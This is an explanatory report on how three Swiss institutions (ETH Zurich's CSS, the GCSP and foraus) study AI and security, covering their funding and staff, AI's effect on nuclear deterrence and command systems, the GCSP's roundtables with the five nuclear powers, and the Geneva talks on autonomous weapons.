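# Swiss Security Policy Research on AI at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, the GCSP and foraus

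## The three institutions and the meaning of Swiss neutrality

Three Swiss institutions have published work on artificial intelligence (AI) and international security since the late 2010s. The Center for Security Studies (CSS) is a research centre at ETH Zurich, a federal technical university. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, hosts discreet talks and publishes policy papers. The Swiss Forum on Foreign Policy (foraus) is a membership association whose volunteers, mainly graduates and young professionals, write recommendations for Swiss foreign policy.

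The CSS and the GCSP receive federal support and routinely work with the defence and foreign ministries, while foraus has looser ties to government and relies on many small grants. Their publications show how people close to a neutral state's security establishment think about the dangers of AI, including catastrophic ones. Some concern AI in weapons and command systems, and others concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that led the field in 2023 no longer counts as frontier AI in 2026. Even in a very dangerous drone, image-recognition software has never counted as frontier AI.

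### Neutrality in law and in policy

Swiss neutrality has a core of law, but most of it is policy. The law of neutrality is the set of international rules that bar a neutral state from giving military support to parties in a war between states and require it to stop them from using its territory. Switzerland may not, for example, let a warring state march troops across the country. Much of this law goes back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. It does not forbid economic sanctions. When Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, held that this was compatible with neutrality.

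These duties apply to wars between states. Outside such wars, they allow considerable military cooperation, although a permanently neutral state cannot join an alliance that would oblige it to fight. Switzerland takes part in international exercises and in the peace-support missions in Kosovo and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to *International cooperation* by the State Secretariat for Security Policy (SEPOS), the defence ministry office that prepares Swiss security policy.

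Neutrality policy is what a neutral state does beyond its legal duties so that others believe it will stay neutral. The government has discretion over this policy, and the Swiss disagree about how it should be used. A lawful measure can still damage Switzerland's credibility in Moscow or Washington, which is one reason why neutrality went to a national vote in September 2026. AI is mostly a matter of neutrality policy rather than neutrality law. The 1907 treaties deal with troops, munitions convoys and telegraph cables, and were written long before trained models or rented computing power existed. Using AI to give direct military support to one side in a war would raise a legal question, but in peacetime it is largely a policy decision whether Switzerland should host an international AI laboratory or whose models its administration should buy.

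Neutrality also supports good offices, the diplomatic term for a third state's help to parties in conflict, such as hosting talks, carrying messages or mediating. For example, Switzerland hosted the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. Both sides must accept the third state, and a reputation for neutrality helps with that. Neutrality is not strictly necessary, however, since Norway, a NATO member, has a long record as a mediator.

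Many such meetings take place in International Geneva, the city's cluster of UN bodies, diplomatic missions, NGOs and research institutes. It matters for AI because much of the diplomacy on weapons and technical standards already happens there, and because Geneva is due to host the world AI summit in 2027. In the foraus *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the organisation's presidency singles out the summit as raising fundamental questions for democracies.

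### The Geneva Centre for Security Policy

The GCSP grew out of this kind of diplomacy. In its 2025 catalogue, it traces its roots to the 1985 summit, which exposed a shortage of expertise in international security. The Swiss government responded with a nine-month course for officials from Switzerland and abroad, and in 1995 it set up the foundation. It also wanted to contribute to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members, and a training centre in Geneva was something a neutral country could offer. Daniel Woker, an early director, credits the idea to Adolf Ogi, then minister of defence.

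The foundation council began with 11 members and had 29 by 2002. Today 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva govern the Centre. All seven of its directors, including the current one, Thomas Greminger, have been ambassadors. More than 1,200 people take its courses each year, and past participants have come from the United States, Russia, China and North Korea. The Centre also hosts "Track 2" dialogues, in which experts without official mandates talk to one another, and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials join them informally.

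Switzerland initiated and funded the GCSP and still supports it. According to the Centre's brochure *Research and Policy Advice*, partners also commission and fund specific projects, while other donors may give more broadly. The Centre also invites donors to support its publication series. The brochure lists the two ministries as working partners. The GCSP studies defence innovation with the Swiss Armed Forces and Stanford University, and runs an annual symposium for the army's General Staff officers. It works with the foreign ministry and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate on human rights in the use of AI against terrorism.

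The GCSP publishes five series: Geneva Papers, Strategic Security Analyses, Policy Briefs, In Focus and Tailored Studies. Readers are likely to come across the first four. Staff members write many of the papers and visiting fellows write others, so an author may be a political scientist on the permanent staff or a biologist visiting for two years.

### The Center for Security Studies

Kurt R. Spillmann founded the CSS in 1986 and ran it with Andreas Wenger from 1997, according to James Madison University's *Center for Security Studies & Conflict Research*. Wenger still led the centre in 2025, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich*. The centre does research, teaching and consulting, and it calls itself a bridge between academia and practice in its profile for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Center for Security Studies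 (CSS) at ETH Zürich*.

As part of ETH Zurich, the CSS shares in a budget that comes mostly from the state. In 2022, the federal government contributed CHF 1,349 million of the university's reported total income of CHF 1,833 million, or close to three quarters. These figures cover the whole university and do not show what the CSS itself costs. Two ministries also support the centre more directly, the defence ministry through a strategic partnership since 2004 and the foreign ministry through a similar one since 2012. *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics by Année Politique Suisse, mentions the defence ministry's support for the CSS alongside its support for the military academy at ETH. The federal armaments office's website hosts the CSS's *Die internationale Zusammenarbeit der Schweiz im Rüstungsbereich*, an applied study of how Switzerland can cooperate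 on armaments through EU, NATO and independent formats, which is a question the ministry has to answer anyway.

The Center for Security Studies' main series for outside readers is *CSS Policy Briefs*. The briefs come out in German, French and English every month except January and August. The series shares its concise format and one of its editors with CSS Analyses in Security Policy, which began in 2006. Each brief names an author and an editor, who are often colleagues at the center. Lucas Renaud wrote the 2026 brief on trends in intelligence work, and Névine Schepers edited it. Renaud also edited a brief by Daniel Möckli, the series editor. A colleague who knows the field therefore reads each brief before publication, which is a real check but differs from the anonymous outside review of an academic journal.

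The Center for Security Studies (CSS) also publishes an annual volume in German, the *Bulletin on Swiss Security Policy*. The 2025 edition contains articles by CSS researchers on drones for the Swiss army and on civil protection, as well as a piece under the name of Federal Councillor Martin Pfister, the defence minister. The Bulletin can therefore include both independent research and a minister's account of his own policy.

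### foraus

A group of students founded foraus in 2009 to give young people a voice on foreign policy, according to the Open Think Tank Network's *The foraus Model*. The association has offices in Bern and Geneva and regional groups in the university cities. In 2025 it had several hundred members, almost 140 of them active volunteers.

foraus had an income of CHF 917,964 in 2025, according to its accounts, *Finanzbericht 2025* (C., Capatt and Helfrich, 2026). Private institutions, most of them foundations, gave the largest share, CHF 428,154. Public bodies gave CHF 275,636, about 30%, and more than half of that came from the Federal Social Insurance Office, which supports foraus as a youth organisation. The foreign ministry gave CHF 52,975, just under 6% of the total and about half of what it had given the year before. The defence ministry is not listed among the donors. foraus relies on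 its members mainly for their labour, as their fees came to only CHF 15,291.

According to the accounts, volunteers spent 1,060 hours on publications, blog posts and media work in 2025, little more than half of one full-time job. They choose their own topics and write the content themselves. Policy Fellows, the association's volunteer experts, produce most of the longer texts. A volunteer Review Board is responsible for scientific standards and quality control. The paid staff, who filled six full-time posts plus three internships, handle publication and launch events.

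In 2025 foraus published only two papers and 33 blog posts. Neither paper was mainly about AI; one dealt with the regulation of large banks and the other with research cooperation with the EU. Its most substantial contribution on AI is still a policy paper from 2019. But foraus does have access to federal officials through a conference it holds with the foreign ministry every autumn, where experts, students and federal employees discuss one topic. The topic in 2025 was the declining role of the dollar.

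### Whose view a publication expresses

GCSP papers carry a disclaimer that the views in them are the authors' own, and the Centre likewise describes its experts' opinions as "solely those of the individuals concerned". The reason is practical, since a foundation with 55 member states could hardly agree on a common position on autonomous weapons, and without the disclaimer its researchers could say very little. foraus has a similar rule that its blog posts represent only their authors' views. Its longer papers are more of a joint product because they pass through the Review Board, though the board vouches for their quality and the recommendations remain those of a few named volunteers. The argument in a CSS brief is also best read as that of the person who signed it.

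SEPOS, by contrast, is the defence ministry's central steering and coordination unit for international security cooperation, and its publications set out official policy or prepare for it. The foreign ministry, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), also speaks for the state. The government and think tanks often work together. FDFA's *International cooperation on security matters* describes informal security dialogues that the ministry runs in Chambésy, Zermatt and Zurich in close cooperation with Swiss think tanks. If a researcher helps at such a meeting and later publishes a paper, that involvement does not make the paper a statement of Swiss policy.

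The disclaimers establish who is responsible for an opinion, but not who chose the question. A partner who commissions a project influences that choice, so the ministries' interests may affect which subjects the CSS and the GCSP study. Drones, armaments cooperation and counter-terrorism are more obvious candidates for funding than the loss of human control over a frontier model, at least for a defence ministry with a small army to equip.

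### People who move between the institutions

Swiss security policy is a small field, and the same names recur. Kevin Kohler was a researcher at the CSS and also wrote for foraus, which still listed him among its active volunteers for 2025. Daniel Möckli has moved between research and government twice. According to Swiss Re's *Daniel Möckli*, he was deputy head of the CSS think tank before he went to the foreign ministry, where he advised Didier Burkhalter, then foreign minister, from 2013 to 2017 and headed policy planning from 2021 to 2024. He also did the writing for the working group that produced a report on the future of Swiss foreign policy up to 2028. He now heads the CSS think tank. His work on coherence in Swiss foreign and security policy is partly about strategies he helped draft, so he knows things few academics do and may be somewhat attached to the result.

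The central figure on AI at the GCSP is Jean-Marc Rickli, its Head of Global and Emerging Risks. The GCSP page *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli* lists a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and earlier posts at King's College London and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. Rickli represents the Centre in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons and co-chairs a working group on emerging security challenges in the Partnership for Peace Consortium, a network linked to NATO. The World Economic Forum page *Tobias Knappe* lists his colleague as a senior project and research officer. Knappe works on emerging security issues and on governance that tries to anticipate new technology. Neither man speaks for the Swiss government, though officials are the GCSP's usual audience.

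### The Polymath Initiative

Rickli founded and directs the Polymath Initiative, which brings working scientists into security policy, and Knappe coordinates it. According to GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative*, engineers and biologists develop technologies without thinking about policy while policymakers fail to keep up, so both need "translators". That page dates the launch to May 2021; the public launch followed on 7 December, according to GCSP's *Webinar “The Good, the Bad and The Ugly* (2021).

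The fellowship programme is designed for four fellows at a time, one each for AI, cybersecurity, neurotechnology and synthetic biology. Fellowships last two years. Fellows attend and contribute to the Centre's workshops and courses in the first year and can write for its publications in the second. The GCSP lists three fellows in each of the first two cohorts, none of them in cybersecurity. The AI fellows were Sandra Scott-Hayward of Queen's University Belfast and then Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork. As part of the 2024 programme of REAIM, an international conference series on responsible AI in the military domain, O'Sullivan and the other two fellows in his cohort spoke on a panel about the convergence of AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology.

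The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has funded the initiative since it began. For the 2025–2027 cohort, it supports two fellowships, and the Long-Term Future Fund supports two more. The fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. It makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI. Through these fellowships, donors worried about human extinction help fund the work of a foundation that Switzerland created for its partnership with NATO.

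The programme's clearest work on catastrophe so far has been about biology. Kevin Esvelt, a fellow from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a Geneva Paper in 2022 on a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among the scientists who warned in *Science* in 2024 about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. The AI papers on the programme's list deal with more conventional security questions. Scott-Hayward wrote about protecting security systems that rely on AI, and Rickli wrote a 2019 chapter, which predates the initiative, on how AI could affect nuclear deterrence.

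## Strategic stability and nuclear command

Jean-Marc Rickli of the GCSP has written about AI and nuclear deterrence since at least 2018, when he published a magazine article, *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*. He wrote a fuller chapter for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a volume that Vincent Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). From 2022 to 2024, the GCSP also helped bring together experts from the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss AI in nuclear command. The writing and the meetings both depend on the concept of strategic stability, which specialists define in more than one way.

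### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up arms quickly. Rickli's definition in Boulanin's volume is similar but adds that rivals must reassure one another. Boulanin uses a definition by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, in which states are confident that no adversary could undermine their deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. Two states that keep building missiles although neither doubts its own deterrent are therefore stable by Podvig's definition but unstable by Rickli's.

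Both definitions rest on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that loses nine in ten of its missiles to a surprise attack still has this capability if the remaining ones can destroy several of the attacker's cities. When two rivals both have the capability, strategists speak of mutually assured destruction.

A leader with a secure arsenal can wait in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would suffer 50 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 40 from the rival's weakened retaliation if the state struck first. Striking first reduces the expected damage only if the leader thinks the rival's attack is more than 80% likely (40 divided by 50). If better tracking of the rival's missiles cuts the retaliation to 10 units, the threshold falls to 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, and its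 fear of being attacked gives it a reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Arms-race incentives work over years. A state that fears for its launchers may build more of them, which can make a first strike less attractive to the other side. An arms race can therefore weaken the incentive to attack, although it is expensive and increases suspicion. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* adds crises to the definition of stability, which it says lasts only if rivals can also manage them.

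A nuclear war could start by accident even if neither side had an incentive to attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alert up his chain of command. According to Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, writing in Boulanin's volume, Petrov did so because the system was new, the few missiles it reported made no sense as a first strike, and his gut feeling was against it. Both superpowers had large second-strike forces at the time, but these would not have helped if Petrov had believed the alert. A related danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict intensifies through acts that neither side meant as escalation. For example, a conventional strike on a radar station may also disable the enemy's nuclear early warning.

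Accidents are more likely to lead to war when nuclear forces are vulnerable. A state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to launch them on warning, before anyone has had time to check whether the alarm is real.

### Tracking hidden forces

Before nuclear powers put missiles on submarines, a planner could at least imagine destroying all of an opponent's bombers and silos in one attack. Rickli argues that missile submarines made deterrence stable because no attacker could find them all, and that AI could undermine this stability. Surveillance systems could combine data from many sensors to locate the submarines, and unmanned underwater vehicles could then chase them. Combining data in this way could also reveal missiles on aircraft or trucks. Rickli considers this the main short-term danger to deterrence, although he concedes that the technology for hunting submarines is not mature.

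Sensor fusion combines weak clues. A satellite radar image may show a long vehicle that could be a launcher or a timber lorry. A radio intercept places a missile unit somewhere in the same valley, and records of past exercises show which forest roads the unit tends to use. No single clue would justify an attack, but together they may narrow the search to a few kilometres. Software can go through far more clues than human analysts can and repeat the search every few minutes.

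Rickli's account is too simple in places. He lists silos among the targets that AI could help find, but satellites photographed most silos decades ago, and their protection comes from concrete and numbers. Submarines were never perfectly hidden either, since the US Navy trailed some Soviet boats during the Cold War. AI would worsen an old problem for submarines and could create a more serious one for land-based mobile launchers, whose safety depends almost entirely on not being found.

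The early evidence for the threat was modest. Sauer names two American programmes: Perdix, a swarm of small drones whose successors might search for mobile launchers, and Sea Hunter, an unmanned trimaran that can detect and pursue submarines. He doubts that either could upset the nuclear order by itself, and notes that experts sharply disagree about whether the oceans will ever become "transparent". He worries more that such systems shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which presses the other side to use its weapons before it loses them. Sauer and Jürgen Altmann had made a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Boulanin was more sceptical. In the United Nations University's *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, he called the loss of the submarine deterrent a very theoretical scenario for the foreseeable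 future, because of limits in sensors and power supply as well as in AI.

That judgement dates from 2018, and image recognition has improved greatly since then. But light and radio waves still travel only short distances through seawater, and underwater drones still have limited battery life, so Boulanin's scepticism is more convincing for submarines than it would be for trucks. SIPRI (2025) continues to warn that autonomy in systems able to attack nuclear forces may threaten second-strike capability, even when those systems carry only conventional weapons.

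### An example with fifty launchers

Much depends on the last few percentage points of tracking, as a hypothetical example shows. A state's entire arsenal is fifty mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 0.80 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten launchers survive (50 × 0.20), and the chance that none survives is about 0.001% (0.80^50). The attacker would almost certainly suffer retaliation.

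Now suppose AI improves the tracking and raises the probability of destroying any one launcher to 0.98. On average one launcher survives, and the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or about 36%. An increase of less than a quarter in the probability of destroying any one launcher has made the destruction of all fifty about 25,000 times as likely.

The two sides are likely to read this 36% differently. The attacker faces a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives, perhaps with several warheads, which is a terrible risk if it could mean losing a capital city. The defender faces a more than one-in-three chance of losing every launcher, which is a strong reason to launch on warning. Tracking may therefore frighten the defender into a dangerous posture even when it is too poor to tempt a cautious attacker.

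The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely when one network tracks them all. The network finds nearly every launcher if it works, but misses most of them if the defender jams its satellites or the software misreads the terrain. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the network works, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.98, and a 25% chance that it fails, in which case the probability drops to 0.26. The average probability is still 0.80 and an average of ten launchers still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.001% to about 27%.

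An intelligence service that reports only the average would miss this difference. The attacker would be gambling, because the attack would either succeed almost completely or fail and leave about 37 launchers intact, and it could not test the network under real conditions without starting the war.

### Decoys, mobility and better warning

The defender can also respond, and some responses are cheap. In the same example, suppose the state adds fifty decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, and the attacker has only fifty weapons. On average, the attacker aims 25 weapons at real launchers. Even if each shot has a 0.98 probability of destroying its target, about half of the launchers survive. Decoys therefore reduce the incentive to strike first, but they may increase the incentive to build up arms, because the attacker can restore its chances by buying more weapons.

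A mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can, roads permitting, be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen after half an hour, which is about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. A single sighting is therefore not enough to destroy it, and an attacker must track it almost continuously or steer the weapon in flight.

AI could also help a defending state hide its launchers. Rickli warns that an adversary can fool image-recognition software with carefully altered inputs, and he treats this as a danger to early warning. A defender could exploit the same weakness, for example by testing camouflage against recognition software until it classifies a launcher as a lorry.

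War on the Rocks published a broader version of this argument in 2022. Long-endurance unmanned aircraft and submarines could provide surveillance that survives enemy countermeasures, which would reduce a state's fear of losing its leadership and nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Better warning also gives a state time to move its launchers out of garrison.

The balance between tracking and hiding will differ by country. Better tracking of trucks is tolerable for a state with many missile submarines, but not for one with a small arsenal based entirely on land. This is compatible with political scientist Michael Horowitz's argument in the *Texas National Security Review* (2026) that the relationship between AI and stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, even if armed forces learn with experience to trust machines less blindly.

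### Decision time and false alarms

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors that detect an attack, the people and computers that assess it and the channels that carry orders to the forces. These systems have long used automation. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research notes in Boulanin's volume that both superpowers were interested in AI for NC3 as early as the 1960s because they wanted to give leaders more time for critical decisions. Boulanin thinks machine learning could be used at every stage, from early warning to weapons delivery, but he expects improvements in quality rather than fundamental change.

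Rickli believes that AI will leave leaders with less time to decide. He cites Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon recognise objects in drone footage so that soldiers could process data two or three times faster. He imagines "AI advisers" that assess a nuclear threat and plan the response. Combined with hypersonic missiles, they could drastically cut the roughly 30 minutes that he estimates leaders have to decide. Leaders would also have to trust results whose origin nobody can trace, from software that reproduces the biases of its training data.

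Faster analysis by itself gives a leader more time to decide. If a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, cutting the assessment from ten minutes to two gives the leader eight more minutes. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, participants at a 2018 conference in Beijing, organised by SIPRI and a Chinese research institute, said that AI in early warning could give military commanders extra time to decide whether to retaliate and on what scale.

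Whether AI shortens decisions depends on how armed forces use the time it saves. In an earlier chapter of Boulanin's volume, Horowitz suggests that the greatest risk may come from conventional war fought at machine speed. A nuclear-armed state that fears being outpaced in such a war, and does not trust its second-strike capability, might adopt launch on warning or even strike first. SIPRI also attributes the pressure on decision time to non-nuclear uses of AI, and adds that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. Rickli's conclusion is therefore more convincing about how an opponent's AI affects a leader's decision time than about how the leader's own advisers affect it.

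He considers it unlikely that a failed algorithm will start a nuclear war on its own, because states want humans to keep control of the launch decision. He thinks escalation from incorrect information is far more likely, partly because data is scarce. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency points out in the same volume that machine learning needs large numbers of recorded or simulated examples, which many key military problems lack. No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so a warning system has to learn from tests and simulations and may fail when a real event looks different.

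An adversary could also cause the error deliberately. Rickli describes a "black box attack", in which the attacker cannot see inside the target system but trains a substitute model that behaves similarly. The attacker then looks for data that fool the substitute and feeds them to the target. A third party with no nuclear weapons of its own could try this in a crisis.

The assumption that states want humans in control may not hold, at least for Russia. Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI reports in the same volume that Russia decided in 2011 to reactivate the Soviet Union's automated command system for nuclear retaliation. Sauer writes that the status and full scope of this system, known as Dead Hand, are still unknown. Such a system makes a second strike more certain even if an attack kills the leadership, which removes one reason to launch early, but it also raises the risk of an accident.

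### Advantages for the attacker, real and perceived

Rickli also expects AI to favour attackers more generally. He argues that attacks will typically become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute, and that more actors will be able to carry them out because copying software costs almost nothing. The *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* article *Swords and Shields* lists examples that favour defenders. Mines are very simple autonomous weapons that hold ground, and ships and tanks use automatic systems to shoot down incoming projectiles. But radar-hunting missiles favour the attacker, and even a defensive system can protect an invading army.

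Rickli himself has since become more cautious. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), he and his GCSP colleague Tobias Knappe write that the balance could shift either way, although AI agents could speed up attacks and behave in ways nobody planned. They describe agents in NC3 as a speculative case.

The 2019 chapter is strongest on perception. A state that wrongly believes its rival can find its submarines may build more missiles or put them on higher alert, just as it might if the belief were true. Rickli cites Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, who hold that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on perceptions as on real capabilities. His example is a March 2018 speech in which Vladimir Putin praised a nuclear-capable underwater drone as fast, quiet and almost invulnerable, claims that outsiders could not check.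 The argument does not depend on the technology working, so slow progress in underwater sensors does not weaken it.

Rickli recommends that the nuclear powers communicate clearly and accurately about their AI capabilities, "with the highest priority". This would help reduce false fears but could make justified ones worse. If a state proved that it could track every one of its rival's submarines, the disclosure would be deeply destabilising even though it was accurate. Software is also hard to inspect. Satellites can count silos but cannot show how well a tracking algorithm performs, so it is hard to tell an exaggerated claim from an accurate one.

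Later work at the GCSP was broader. *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2023) covers military uses of AI in general and opens with the debate over whether AI will bring the next military revolution. The CSS appears to have published little on AI and nuclear weapons in particular. Its closest work is on cyber security. A 2022 book edited by Andreas Wenger, the centre's director, and his colleague Myriam Dunn Cavelty includes a chapter by Matteo Bonfanti on AI and the balance between attack and defence in that field. Most of the three Swiss institutions' work on AI and nuclear weapons comes from the GCSP, largely from Rickli.

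### The roundtables with the five nuclear powers

The GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank from Mumbai, also ran a dialogue with participants from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), the dialogue ran from 2022 to 2024 and dealt with global catastrophic risks, with a focus on AI and other technologies in nuclear command, including decision-support systems.

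The organisers held four roundtables in person and several online conferences, and consulted the five states' disarmament ambassadors separately. The last roundtable took place in Geneva from 4 to 6 December 2024, with political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists. The meetings are part of a wider effort to reduce nuclear risk, the Normandy P5 Initiative, named after a 2019 peace manifesto. Digital Watch's *Geneva Centre for Security Policy* dates the initiative's first expert meetings to 2021 and mentions a December 2023 session on AI and NC3, after which the GCSP made that topic the focus of its work for 2024.

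Some of the money came from donors concerned with catastrophic risk. The Strategic Foresight Group names the Future of Life Institute and Normandy for Peace as supporters. The institute, an American non-profit, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Digital Watch also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a supporter of the 2024 work. The Polymath fellowships have similar donors.

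The December meeting concentrated on three principles. Humans should keep control of all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of what an AI system tells them. Operators should be able to understand how the algorithms work and have their outputs explained. The use of AI should comply with international humanitarian law. The organisers also proposed voluntary national measures and joint steps for the five powers. They want an international framework limited to the nuclear domain, which would be much narrower than a global compact on extreme AI risks. The organisers' short published summary does not record which participants accepted which principle.

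The most concrete proposal is that a state using probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source of information to check for false alarms. The United States already uses two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars. The benefit depends on the two sources making independent errors. If two systems each give a false alarm in one hour out of a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour one time in ten thousand. If both were trained on the same simulated attacks, the same unusual event may trigger false alarms in both, and the second system adds little protection.

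The organisers were less hopeful about transparency, which they considered ideal but difficult because meaningful transparency would need robust verification, which "do[es] not appear practical in the short term". This complicates Rickli's 2019 recommendation, because states can still tell one another about their AI systems but for now have few ways to check what they are told.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but had no part in the format. Some of them may have the least reason to be confident in their second-strike capability. SIPRI consulted more widely for its own project, holding workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, draws on all four, including the discussions in Sri Lanka on South Asia.

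In November 2024, a few weeks before the dialogue's last roundtable, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The participants in Geneva discussed how to put the agreement into practice. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and it covered two of the five states represented in the dialogue.

The agreement between Biden and Xi was also narrower than the first of the Geneva principles. The White House account of their meeting refers to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Strategic Foresight Group wants human control to extend to the assessment on which that decision rests. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president personally ordered a nuclear strike in response, the order would satisfy the agreement, but it would meet the Geneva principle only if someone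 had checked the alarm.

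## Autonomous weapons and human control

States have discussed human control of conventional weapons in Geneva since 2014, a decade before the GCSP's last roundtable on nuclear command. Decisions about using these weapons, such as whether a drone should attack a truck, are smaller and far more frequent than decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Switzerland has contributed papers to the talks since at least 2016, and a Swiss diplomat presided over the conference that decided in November 2026 how the talks should continue.

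### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may limit where and for how long it operates. But that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A weapon can meet this definition without AI, as an anti-personnel mine does by reacting to pressure alone.

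A remotely operated drone, however advanced, falls outside the definition as long as its operator chooses the target and decides to fire. Software that recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, also falls outside it, because in principle a person still decides whether to attack. In practice that person may contribute very little. If a program proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer must approve each of them, the officer has 30 seconds per target, which is hardly enough to check the evidence. The GCSP calls this "nominal human control" in its *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), which cites research showing that people trust machines too much, especially when they are stressed and short of time.

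A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Whether it is an autonomous weapon depends on how its crew uses it. If an operator watches the video and picks out a vehicle, the munition is remotely operated. If it searches for radar signals by itself and dives at the first match, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. One model may offer both modes, and investigators who find the wreckage may be unable to tell which mode the crew used.

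The best-known case shows how hard this is to establish. A UN report described a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that hunted people in Libya in March 2020, and Swissinfo's *Ban on ‘killer robots’ faces showdown in Geneva* (2022) treated it as the first use of an autonomous lethal weapon. The GCSP was more careful two years later and thought it unlikely that anyone had yet used an advanced weapon in a "fully" autonomous way. In August 2026 neither the UN nor the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, could confirm any use of autonomous weapons able to target people, as Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

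Automatic air defence on a ship clearly meets the definition. It detects an incoming missile and shoots at it while the crew only supervises, because a fast missile leaves no time to approve each shot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that most navies have had such systems for decades. In Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, considers the risk to civilians limited at sea. He is more worried about weapons that search for targets, even munitions that home in on radar, since civilians may also depend on the radar.

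The definition therefore includes a weapon that hardly anyone wants to ban. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC fears that armed forces are now loosening these limits. Rules on what these weapons may target, where and for how long will matter more than whether a weapon is classed as autonomous.

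States nevertheless argue at length about how to define autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe two disputes from 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a definition without "identify" might include ordinary guided missiles. Many states, including Switzerland, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, although Switzerland's own 2024 definition lists identification as a separate function.

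### The expert group and its mandate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. The group consists of government delegations and decides by consensus, so a single state can block any result.

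By 2019 the group had agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Support then grew for a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. For 2024 to 2026, states asked the group to draft the elements of an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, updated a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

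Much of the argument concerned the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which recognises that a ship's air defence on the open sea needs less supervision than a munition over a city. Most states accepted the phrase but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control. The United States regards control as one useful way of complying with the law and objects, as reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, that states interpret the term differently.

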